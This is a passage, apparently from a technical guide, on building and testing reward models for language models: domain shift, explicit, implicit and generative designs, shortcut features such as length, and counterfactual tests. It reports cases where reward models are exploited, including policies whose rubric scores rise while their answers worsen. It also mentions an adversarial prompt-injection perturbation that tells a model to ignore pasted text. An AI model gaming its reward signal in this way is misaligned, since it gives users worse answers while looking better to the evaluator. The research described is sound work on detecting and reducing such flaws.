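Some questions about a new domain take few comparisons to answer. To learn whether patients value warnings, the company can have raters compare medical answers that differ by one warning. If the true weight is between the 0.2 and 1.8 considered earlier, each comparison adds between 0.12 and 0.25 to the information. A standard error of 0.2 requires information of 25, or roughly 100 to 200 comparisons, which is enough to distinguish a weight of 0.2 from one of 1.8. However, thousands of features may have shifted at the same time.

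In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) adapted reward models to four Indian languages without retraining them. They put labelled examples of good and bad answers in the prompt before the response to be scored. The examples came from better-resourced related languages such as Hindi and Bengali. They trained a search model to find examples that help the reward model separate good answers from bad ones. Training the search model required some good and bad answers in the target language but no comparisons. The table gives pairwise accuracy on translated safety questions for an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

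| Examples in the prompt | Bodo | Santali | Manipuri | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 62.5% |
| Random | 55.4% | 45.9% | 45.4% | 56.5% |
| Most similar | 57.5% | 45.8% | 50.9% | 68.3% |
| Chosen by RELIC | 64.3% | 67.9% | 62.8% | 77.7% |

Without examples, the reward model was close to guessing in three of the languages. Random examples hardly helped and sometimes made it worse. On another dataset, even the most similar examples lowered accuracy in Santali from 61.0% to 54.7%.

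RELIC's gains are large, but its accuracy of 63% to 68% is still too low for choosing the best of many responses. The questions and answers were translations, so the language changed but the standard of quality did not. RELIC also selects examples separately for each response, so the two responses are scored with different prompts, and part of the difference between their scores may reflect the examples instead of the answers.

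Prompts from the new domain help most on that domain. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* also compared training on real users' prompts with training on synthetic ones. On new prompts from the same users, the NVIDIA team's model beat the model it started from 70.5% of the time after training on real prompts and 67.3% after training on synthetic ones. On a separate benchmark, synthetic prompts did slightly better, 73.3% to 71.6%, though the margins of error overlap. A company with no medical users yet can therefore reasonably start with synthetic prompts and replace them as real questions arrive.

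### A procedure for entering a new domain

1. Gather prompts from the people who will use the system, remove near-duplicates, and set aside a random sample of whole prompts for testing before choosing anything else.
2. Generate several responses to each remaining prompt with language models of different strengths, including the policy that the reward model will help train.
3. Compute the variance of the predicted margins using the existing comparisons, and look at the pairs with the largest values to see which differences nobody has tested.
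4. Run a pilot on about 50 prompts, with several pairs per prompt and two or more raters on some of them. Use it to estimate V_b and V_w, set the number of comparisons per prompt, and rewrite the instructions if raters disagree about what they are judging.
5. Choose half of the first batch at random and half with the past-aware D-optimal rule. Set every p to one half at first, because the old model's probabilities may be wrong in the new domain.
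6. Shuffle the order in which raters see the two responses, collect the labels and retrain. Later batches can use the new model's probabilities, and should be as small as the raters' schedule allows.
7. After a few batches, train one model with the random half and another with the selected half, adding the old comparisons to both. If the second is no better on the test prompts, choose the rest at random.
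8. Stop buying comparisons of a given kind when they no longer improve accuracy on the test prompts. If the variance is already small but accuracy is still poor, spend the rest of the budget on better features or clearer instructions for raters.

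## Choosing the type of reward model

There are three common ways to turn a language model into a reward model. Even when all three start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons, they often rank answers to new prompts differently because each computes its score differently.

### How each design computes a score

An explicit reward model is the default design described earlier. Its linear layer, called a scoring head, multiplies the features h by a list of weights w:

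r(x, A) = w · h(x, A)

An implicit reward model is a by-product of fine-tuning a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its score is

r(x, A) = β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x))

Here π(A | x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model writes exactly response A to prompt x, π_ref(A | x) is the same probability before fine-tuning, and β is a constant. If fine-tuning makes a response ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the response scores 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to these scores.

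A generative reward model takes an instruction, the prompt and both responses, and generates "A" or "B" for the preferred one, sometimes after generating an explanation. The probability of that label serves as the model's confidence. To score a single response, *GRAM* compares it with a reference response in both orders and averages the two probabilities that the response being scored is preferred.

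A generative model that chooses between two responses without writing out reasons resembles a scoring head. It computes the log-odds of "A" over "B" by multiplying its final features by the difference between two rows of weights, one for each letter. This is also a linear layer, but its features describe both responses together. Its weights come from earlier training on text, whereas a scoring head's weights usually start out random. The log-odds also don't have to equal a difference between two scores, so the generative model can represent preferences that run in a cycle.

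### Why implicit models depend on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how training on one comparison changes the score of a response to some other prompt. They assume that only the last layer changes. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

The new response's reward increases if its features align better with those of the chosen response than with those of the rejected one. Its wording affects the reward only through these features, so if the language model represents "discard the chicken" and "throw the chicken away" in nearly the same way, a comparison that raises the reward for one also raises it for the other.

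The score of an implicit model is a sum over tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model writes one at a time. Training therefore changes a new response's score by a sum of terms, one for each pairing of its tokens with a token of a training response. For a chosen training response, the term is positive if the two tokens are identical and their contexts are similar. If the tokens differ, the term can be negative, especially when each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms are. This is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so making "discard" more likely makes "throw" less likely. A rater who rewards an answer for saying "discard" may therefore lower the score of an answer that gives the same advice in other words.

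Razin and colleagues prove a result for an extreme case in which every response is a single token and the features are fixed. The language model's output layer has one row of weights for each token, and training on a comparison of "yes" with "no" changes only those two rows. If "certainly" and "nope" never appear in training, their rows stay the same and the margin between them stays at 0, so the implicit model ranks them no better than chance, however good the features are. The explicit model's weights settle in the direction that separates the training pairs by the widest possible gap. The model ranks "certainly" above "nope" if that direction places "certainly" higher, which depends on the features placing "certainly" near "yes".

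They then tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Chosen responses agreed and rejected ones disagreed, all in a handful of fixed wordings. Both designs ranked every pair correctly in those wordings, including on new prompts. When the responses were reworded, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones got only about 2% right, ranking nearly every pair backwards.

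That result is a worst case because the models had so few wordings to learn from. In more realistic tests, Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either 2,000 chat comparisons or 1,000 maths comparisons, this time updating all the layers. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the test responses. The generative models in these tests were given one response at a time and output "Yes" or "No" for whether it was correct, without writing reasons.

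| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Chat | The same, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| Chat | The same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Chat | The same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| Chat | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 49.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
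| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.6% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% | 91.8% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% | 56.3% |

The models trained on maths give the clearest support for the theory. The two designs do equally well on held-out problems from the same source, but the implicit models' accuracy falls to chance when the maths is worded differently. The chat results support the theory less. Paraphrasing lowers the accuracy of both designs by 6 to 7 points, and translation lowers it more for the explicit models than for the implicit ones. Implicit models are less accurate in all four chat tests mainly because they are already 10 points behind on ordinary test responses. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to wording too, since even these responses use different words from the training responses.

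Implicit models did better on two of the three tests of chat-trained models in a new domain. Razin and colleagues did not establish why. Better maths ability seems an unlikely explanation, because the implicit models scored 74% on RewardBench maths after training on chat and 51% after training on maths.

### An explanation that fails

Others had suggested that implicit models do worse because their task is harder. Raising an implicit model's score for a correct answer means making the model more likely to write it, and producing an answer is often harder than checking one.

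Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to check whether answers are correct without learning to write correct ones. It can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). When δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most about 2.7 in a million.

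They confirmed this with a puzzle about routes through a network of ten points. A correct route visits every point once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find in large networks. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models (98.0%), yet never generated a correct route. Two smaller differences between the designs also did not explain the gap, which remained when the researchers gave explicit models features from the middle of the response or removed the division by π_ref from implicit ones.

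### The earlier evidence on implicit models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already found a gap between explicit and implicit reward models, using language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two performed about equally on held-out data from the training source, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

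Lin and colleagues also changed prompts and responses separately, and implicit models did worse in both tests. In one, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles, with labels from the same group of raters. In the other, the prompts stayed the same but a different language model wrote the responses.

The distance between the old and new domains may explain why the result on news articles seems to contradict the implicit models' success on maths and code in the 2025 paper. Summarising news is much closer to summarising Reddit posts than code is to chat, and Lin and colleagues did not test code or reasoning. The cooking company's move to medicine looks more like the move from Reddit to news, because it keeps the format of ordinary questions and answers.

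### Generative models and unlabelled responses

*GRAM* compares generative models with scoring heads trained on the same preference pairs. The table shows accuracy on new pairs from the training source and on RewardBench, a standard test set of pairs from other sources.

| Design | Same source, 8B | RewardBench, 8B | Same source, 3B | RewardBench, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | 69.3% | 74.1% | 68.3% | 72.8% |
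| Scoring head, regularised | 72.7% | 77.4% | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 70.6% | 83.6% |

The plain generative models score 2 to 3 points below the plain scoring heads on data from the training source, but 6 points above them on RewardBench. A builder who tested only on data from that source would pick the design that does worse on new prompts.

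*GRAM* suggests that scoring heads overfit because their task is too easy to learn, but it doesn't test this directly. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, generative models averaged the same as explicit models on reworded chat. *GRAM*'s generative models may do better because they read both responses together, whereas those in the Razin experiments read one at a time. But *GRAM* also used 400,000 comparisons instead of 2,000, so the cause remains uncertain.

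The full GRAM method adds a training stage that needs no raters. The language model first learns to write pairs of responses to each prompt, and only then learns from comparisons which response is better. That second stage uses label smoothing, which aims for a 90% probability on the rater's choice instead of 100%. The loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.1m

and is smallest at m = log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, so a response that won its only comparison no longer pulls the margin towards infinity. By itself, label smoothing added only 0.7 points on RewardBench for the 8B model.

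For someone entering a new domain, the more useful result concerns summaries. Each model saw 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, but the unlabelled responses in the first stage varied:

- no first stage: 56.5%
- general responses with all summaries removed: 67.4%
- general responses including summaries: 71.6%
- summaries only: 74.7%

The cooking company could likewise generate 100,000 pairs of medical answers and train its reward model on them before any rater sees any of them. This can teach the model how medical answers differ, but not which ones people prefer.

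### Reasons and rubrics

Having a reward model write out its reasons before it judges could help most where the features miss a relevant difference between responses. For example, a model that first writes down the temperatures in two chicken recipes can use the difference between 74°C and 47°C when it compares them.

Some of the best evidence that this helps on unfamiliar problems comes from value models, which predict how well a language model's attempt at a task will turn out. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained a generative and a conventional version on the same maths problems. The generative version's squared error was modestly lower on similar problems and over 50% lower on a harder competition. But maths answers are either right or wrong, and the advantage may be smaller for preferences. On Chinese legal questions, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually made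 judgements more accurate. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges on images and text, found clear gains for models with 8 billion parameters but little gain for those with about 30 billion.

Training a generative reward model to reason well about some subjects may not help it much on others. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained such models on three specialist domains and tested them on ordinary chat. The model scored 59.4% before this training, 58.1% after training with the standard method, and 61.0% after training with the paper's own method.

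Training usually rewards only the final verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this is a mistake, because a correct verdict doesn't show that the reasons were sound. With only two possible verdicts, irrelevant reasons still lead to the correct one about half the time.

A more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges of stories to write out their reasoning and others to give only a verdict, then used both kinds to train policies. A separate, larger judge supplied the training labels and rated the policies' stories. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched settings the policy reached a higher peak rating when trained with a verdict-only judge. With 4-billion-parameter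 models, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 on a chess-style rating scale, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501.

Reasoning may not be the cause. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the larger judge gave verdicts without reasons, so it may have shared the preferences of the judges that did the same. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. The experiment still shows that a judge's accuracy on existing responses can be a poor guide to its performance once a policy's writing starts to change.

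Rubrics make the reasons more explicit. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a design in which one model writes a list of criteria for the prompt and another uses the list to judge the two responses. For the ibuprofen question, the list might include naming the effect on blood pressure. The hope is that a general ability to write criteria will carry over to new prompts better than weights fitted to old prompts.

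Results conflict on whether rubric-based judges outscore scoring-head models. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports an average of 89.4 on four benchmarks for its rubric-based judge, against 84.3 for the best openly available scoring-head model. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the scoring-head model Skywork scored 90.3, against 87.2 for the rubric-based judge. That judge scored 87.0 without any rubric and 78.5 with rubrics it wrote itself. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also found that writing rubrics on the fly can lower accuracy, and attributes this to rigid criteria.

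The scores by category in *Support Vector Rubrics* are more informative than the averages. On prompts with precise instructions, the rubric-based judge scored 81.9 and Skywork scored 64.1. On one safety benchmark, Skywork scored 96.7 and the rubric-based judge scored 72.4. Skywork's developers had trained it on comparisons dedicated to safety, while precise instructions differ from prompt to prompt and are hard to cover in advance. These results are consistent with scoring heads doing best where comparisons cover the relevant differences, and rubrics doing best where each prompt contains its own standard.

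A rubric also measures only the qualities it lists. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a policy on rubric scores raised its coverage of the required points from 26.6 to 32.1, but the appropriateness of its answers fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

### The language model underneath

Changing the base model can matter as much as changing the design. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models on the same data. Replacing the popular Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved RewardBench scores by 3% to 14%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently better. Base models' scores on some public benchmarks correlated with reward-model accuracy at 0.8 or more but were poor at identifying the few best models, so it is worth trying several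 base models.

The language model's stage of training also matters. A reward model built on the raw Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9, while one built on Tulu 3, a version of the same model trained on examples of following instructions, scored 84.2. Reward models built on later versions of Tulu 3 scored 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 after a final round of reinforcement learning. These results cover one model family and one benchmark, but where developers publish intermediate versions, the version trained only to follow instructions is worth testing.

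The choice of base model also affects a reward model's preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, even after controlling for the source and amount of preference data. On a prompt unlike any in the comparisons, part of the score may therefore come from the base model's pretraining text rather than from the raters.

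Fine-tuning can damage useful features, for example by merging the features for warnings and length into one. In 2024, Yang and colleagues proposed a regularised scoring head to limit this. Their method adds a second training loss for predicting the text of responses, so the network has to keep features that are useful for writing. In *GRAM*'s tests, this raised the 8B model's RewardBench score by 3.3 points but lowered the 3B model's by 1.6. Freezing some of the network's parameters raised the 8B model's score by 0.8 points and lowered the 3B model's by 2.3. Given these mixed results, neither method is a safe default, though both are easy to try.

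### Ratings in place of comparisons

A rating can carry more information than a comparison, because scores of 5 and 1 show that two responses are far apart, while a comparison records only which one won. Ahrabian and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the model learns to predict ratings for several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, by minimising squared error. The builder then chooses the weights that make the sum of those predictions best match a set of comparisons.

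Models trained on ratings have topped RewardBench several times, but their data and base models differed from those of their rivals. Ahrabian and colleagues used both training methods, but their aim was to compare base models, so their study doesn't settle whether ratings improve ranking. Ratings also vary with each rater's generosity, as the film ratings did. A company that already has ratings can convert them into comparisons, train one model on each, and keep whichever better ranks responses to new prompts. Ratings have a clearer advantage when scores must be comparable between prompts.

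### Which design to build

For the cooking company, a scoring head on a carefully chosen base model is the sensible starting point because it takes little compute to run and the variance calculation applies to it directly. To pick the best of 30 answers, it scores each answer once. A generative model that keeps the winner of each comparison needs 29 comparisons, or 58 if it checks both orders, and each comparison takes longer if the model writes reasons.

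A generative model is the strongest alternative for ranking responses to prompts that differ a lot from the compared ones. Its advantage is less clear when its scores are used for reinforcement learning. *RRC* (2026) trained both designs on the same data and found that the generative model ranked responses much better but improved the trained policy only slightly. *RRC* attributes the small improvement to the generative model's training, which teaches it which response is better but not how far apart the scores should be.

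Generative models can also be sensitive to how a prompt is phrased. On *RMGAP*, where each prompt asks for a particular style, the best scoring-head model reached 70.0% pairwise accuracy. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model scored from 43.8% to 66.8%, depending on how the researchers obtained its judgements. Generative models also tended to trade accuracy against consistency when the prompt was reworded. Most of them had not been specially trained as judges, so *RMGAP* is a weaker test of the generative design than *GRAM*'s.

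An implicit model makes sense mainly when the company has already run DPO and wants a second set of scores without training another model. In *RMGAP*, the Tulu 3 reward model with a scoring head scored 62.7% and its DPO counterpart 55.4%. The results on maths and code are a reason to test the implicit model on medical prompts, but not to rely on it without that test.

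## Finding rules that hold only on the compared prompts

Suppose the cooking company trains a scoring head that ranks 80% of its comparisons correctly. If the longer response won 80% of those comparisons, a program that counts words would do equally well. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use this example in *RRM* to show that a good fit proves little. In the 700,000 public comparisons they trained on, the longer response won about 60% of the time.

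Testing on a held-out tenth of the cooking prompts won't reveal that a reward model scores responses by counting words. The same raters judged the same kinds of answers in both sets, so if longer responses usually win in the training comparisons, they usually win in the held-out ones too. The test catches a model that has memorised particular responses, but not one that relies on a pattern found throughout the comparison data.

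Even a test set from a different source can have such a pattern. In the maths part of RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final result in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, and accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The wording of answers can mislead in the same way, especially for implicit models, whose scores Razin and colleagues traced to particular tokens.

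### Rewards that ignore the prompt

A reward model can even fit its training data without using the prompts. Nearly every comparison contains two responses that appear nowhere else, so training can widen the reward margin between them using the responses alone. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of its training datasets. They kept each pair of responses but replaced the prompt with others from the same dataset. The margins stayed centred on their original values, which suggests that the prompt had little effect on them.

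They split the reward into two parts:

r(x, A) = prompt-related reward(x, A) + prompt-free reward(A)

The prompt-free reward is the same whatever the prompt. To estimate it for a pair of responses, they compute the margin m(x′) under many prompts x′ and look for the number d that satisfies

average over x′ of 1 / (1 + exp(−[m(x′) − d])) = 1/2

This d is the prompt-free margin. Once we subtract it, the model prefers each response half the time on average, so any remaining preference must come from the prompt. The left side falls as d rises, so a binary search finds d without training another model.

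Averaging the margins can give the wrong sign. Suppose response A has a margin of +10 over B on one prompt and −1 on four others. The average is +1.2, which favours A, although B scores higher on four of the five prompts. The equation gives d = −0.5, which favours B.

Ideally, each prompt's weight is proportional to how likely it was to produce the two responses. Developers can calculate these weights if they have the language model that generated the responses. Otherwise, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the other sampled prompts. The estimate depends on that fixed weight. If the pair's own prompt gets all the weight, the whole margin counts as prompt-free.

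During training, the method repeatedly computes d, the reward for the chosen response minus the reward for the rejected one. The model trains on comparisons where d is below a threshold, and the others return to the pool, where they can be drawn again a limited number of times. To set the threshold, the method sorts each batch's values of d into a low and a high cluster and keeps a moving average of the boundary between them. If the model has started to favour length, d is negative when the shorter response won, so the method prioritises those comparisons. When d is large, either the model already ranks the pair confidently and has little to learn from it, or a shortcut such as length accounts for most of the margin and training on the pair would strengthen that shortcut.

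| Training data | Base model | RewardBench, ordinary training | RewardBench, with priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comparisons, longer response wins 80% | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Reddit comparisons plus reversed copies | Llama 3.2 1B | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| 300,000 mixed comparisons | Llama 3 8B | 72% | 82% |
| 300,000 mixed comparisons | Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% |

The reversed copies added to the prompt a request for a very long or very short answer and swapped the winner to match. Without these copies, ordinary training scored 52.0%, so the method recovered nearly all of the loss. The method also raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 35.8% to 44.7% when reward models trained on the Reddit data picked the best of 32 responses.

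A prompt-free margin is sometimes correct. An answer that gives 74°C as the safe temperature for chicken is better than one that gives 47°C, even when both appear under a question about tax. A large d is therefore a reason to check how the responses differ. Mao and colleagues also warn that real rewards may not split into a sum, so they use d to choose training examples but don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

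### Tests that need no new labels

Anyone who can run a reward model can alter its inputs and see how the scores change.

| Change | Reassuring result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Put both responses under an unrelated prompt | The margin shrinks towards 0 | The margin hardly changes |
| Replace the prompt with a generic one, such as "Please reply" | The margin shrinks, unless one response is worse whatever the question | The margin hardly changes |
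| Paraphrase the prompt or both responses | The order stays the same | The order flips |
| Edit one attribute of a response | The score moves only if the attribute matters | The score moves although the quality is the same |

Removing a prompt and replacing it with the wrong one can give very different results. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested reward models that pick the best of several maths solutions. Removing the question lowered the average score for best-of-16 selection by only 0.4 points, to 66.1, while shuffling the questions hurt performance more than any other change tested. These models evidently detect when a solution doesn't match its question, but hardly need the question to choose between solutions. Both tests are therefore worth running, as *Poolwise* (2026) does on released reward models.

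A harder version changes the prompt so that the preference should reverse. *RMGAP* takes four responses in different styles and has a language model write a prompt to suit each one. If we compare each prompt's intended response with the other three, every pair of responses appears twice, with opposite winners. A reward model that ignores the prompt gets exactly half of these comparisons right, so the best scoring head's 70% is only 20 points above that baseline.

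Some details of a prompt should not affect a response's score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. Scores were higher under the white and male versions. A constant shift like this is a prompt offset, so it does no harm when an optimiser compares only responses to the same prompt. But each response also scored about 0.09 (race) or 0.15 (gender) higher under the version it was written for. This second effect does influence training, because it rewards a policy for tailoring its answers to the person's race or gender.

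Comparing a reward model's scores for long and short responses in an existing dataset can't establish that it prefers length, because the long responses may also be more accurate. *RATE* (2024) instead uses a language model to rewrite each response to change a single attribute. Rewriting can also make other changes, such as correcting typos. *RATE* therefore rewrites twice and compares a lengthened response with a version shortened back from it, so that both have been through the rewriter.

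Adding a behaviour to a response and removing it can change the reward model's score by different amounts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests both by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If both edits move the score as predicted, that is stronger evidence that the reward model responds to the behaviour than either result alone.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran tests of this kind on five reward models, four of them among the strongest available. They found:

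- **Length.** An older model preferred wordy solutions to maths problems. Several newer ones had the opposite fault, and were more likely to pick a wrong answer over a right one if the right one was wordy.
- **Confidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
- **Agreement.** On questions the models otherwise got right, they favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24% and 63% of the time.
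- **Style.** Rewards correlated weakly with how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models.

Testing only for a preference for long answers can miss a preference for short ones, as the result on length shows. The developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, and appear to have overcorrected.

### Reading one set of scores

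Return to the two answers on ibuprofen, one with 100 words and two warnings, the other with 300 words and no warnings. Suppose the company's reward model produces these margins in favour of the long answer:

| Input | Margin |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2.0 |
| Four unrelated prompts | 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 |
| "Please reply" | 1.8 |
| Original prompt, paraphrased | 2.1 |
| Long answer cut to 100 words without losing substance | 0.2 |
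| Short answer padded to 300 words without adding substance | 0.1 |

If the original and the four unrelated prompts are weighted equally, d is 1.8, so only 0.2 of the original margin depends on the question. Cutting the long answer removes 1.8 of the margin and padding the short one removes 1.9, so nearly all of the preference comes from length. The paraphrase test could not detect this, because rewording the prompt doesn't change the scores from a rule that counts the words in the answer.

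The company still doesn't know which answer people prefer, and they may even prefer the long one. It has learned that this margin provides almost no evidence either way, and that it needs medical comparisons in which length and warnings vary separately.

If the margin had fallen to about 0 under unrelated prompts and remained after both edits, the preference would depend on how the answers deal with the question. That would rule out length as the explanation, but the model could still be applying a cooking standard to medicine. A single pair is also weak evidence, because any rewrite may change more than intended. Averaging the margins for each test over a few hundred pairs would show whether the pattern is general.

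### What happens when the wording changes

Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench that should not affect how the responses are ranked. The changes included paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. Some were adversarial, such as pasting the chosen response above the prompt with an instruction to ignore the pasted text.

All ten reward models tested, including three generative ones, lost accuracy when RewardBench was changed, and some did worse than chance after certain changes. Among the seven models with scoring heads, the one that was most accurate on the original test was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes. Someone who picks a reward model for its small lead on RewardBench may therefore be picking the one that best fits RewardBench's wording.

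To reduce the problem, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings and added a penalty whenever a response and its paraphrase got different scores:

loss = (score − rating)² + 10 × (score − score of paraphrase)²

The table gives accuracy on the original pairs and then on the altered ones.

| Category | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
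| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy in every category, even though most of the changes were nothing like paraphrasing. Part of this reduction comes from the penalised model's lower accuracy on the unaltered pairs. On the altered pairs, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories and fell by 2 points in safety, which had no dedicated examples in the training data. Responses selected with the penalised model beat those selected with the ordinary one in up to 59% of cases, according to a language-model judge.

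### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Liu and colleagues counter shortcuts by adding training examples on which the shortcuts fail. They combine each prompt's two responses with four from two other randomly chosen prompts. These six responses form 15 pairs, including the original comparison. Eight pairs match a response to the prompt with a response to a different prompt, and the researchers label the on-topic response the winner. In the remaining six, both responses are off-topic, and they label the pair a tie.

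Length doesn't help pick the winner in the eight mixed pairs. The on-topic response and the borrowed one can each be the winner or loser for its own prompt, so each is equally likely to be longer. A word counter that scored 80% on the original comparisons would score (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or 53%, on the original and mixed pairs together. The same argument applies to bold type or a stock opening phrase, so nobody has to list the shortcuts beforehand.

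Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the added examples remove any effect of such features on the preference. But a reward model could also satisfy all of the examples by preferring on-topic answers to off-topic ones and, when both answers are on-topic, preferring the longer one. The borrowed responses don't test how the model chooses between two on-topic answers.

Training reduced the length preference. When reward models picked the best of 64 responses, the average length fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%.

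The gains by category are less dependable. Mao and colleagues reran the method as a baseline, and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did the same. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with ordinary training.

| Experiment | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
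| Mao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | +6 | +8 | +4 |
| Lu and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |

Only the improvement on hard chat questions appears every time. Lu and colleagues used a tenth as many comparisons as the original experiment and had to adapt the method because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't account for ties. Either change might explain why safety and reasoning each moved in the opposite direction from the original results.

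### Rewarding answers that reveal their question

Lu and colleagues start from the idea that a reader can guess the question from a good answer. They train a decoder to reconstruct a prompt's internal representation from a response, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. The four responses to a prompt should have the question in common, while their padding and flattery vary. The reconstruction error then measures how far a response has strayed from its prompt.

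The decoder's error was lower for the original response than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It was no better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues wanted this because the error is meant to supplement the raters' judgements. They add it to the Bradley–Terry loss so that the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses with larger errors.

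Correcting a 9-billion-parameter model raised its RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for the paper's version of Liu's method. With 2 billion parameters, Liu's method scored higher, at 75.5% to 74.5%. In an edit test, the ordinary 9B model favoured one of two lengths about three times in four, while the corrected model split almost evenly. The corrected model also preferred on-topic answers to ones that drifted off topic in 64% of cases, up from 50%. When picking the best of eight responses, the correction raised the length-adjusted win rate only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%.

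Safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller. A harmful request is harder to infer from a refusal than from an answer that complies, so the refusal looks off-topic. Lu and colleagues already switch the correction off for the most extreme 7% of comparisons. The method also can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one on the same subject. For example, the question is easy to infer from "cook the chicken to 47°C", even though the temperature is wrong.

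### Removing a direction from the features

The correction in *One Bias After Another* needs no retraining. Fein and colleagues collect responses with and without an attribute, such as hedging, and average the final features of each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then replace each response's features h with

h − (p · h)p

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. With a linear scoring head, this has the same effect as removing that part from the head's weights.

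The correction reduced the preferences about length and hedging, and made the scores of three of the five models depend less on the order of answer options. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. On new chat prompts with 64 responses each, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

How much of the direction to remove depends on the reward model. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level a model scored highest and whether that model could identify the correct answer. Removing the whole direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, which did better when they removed only half.

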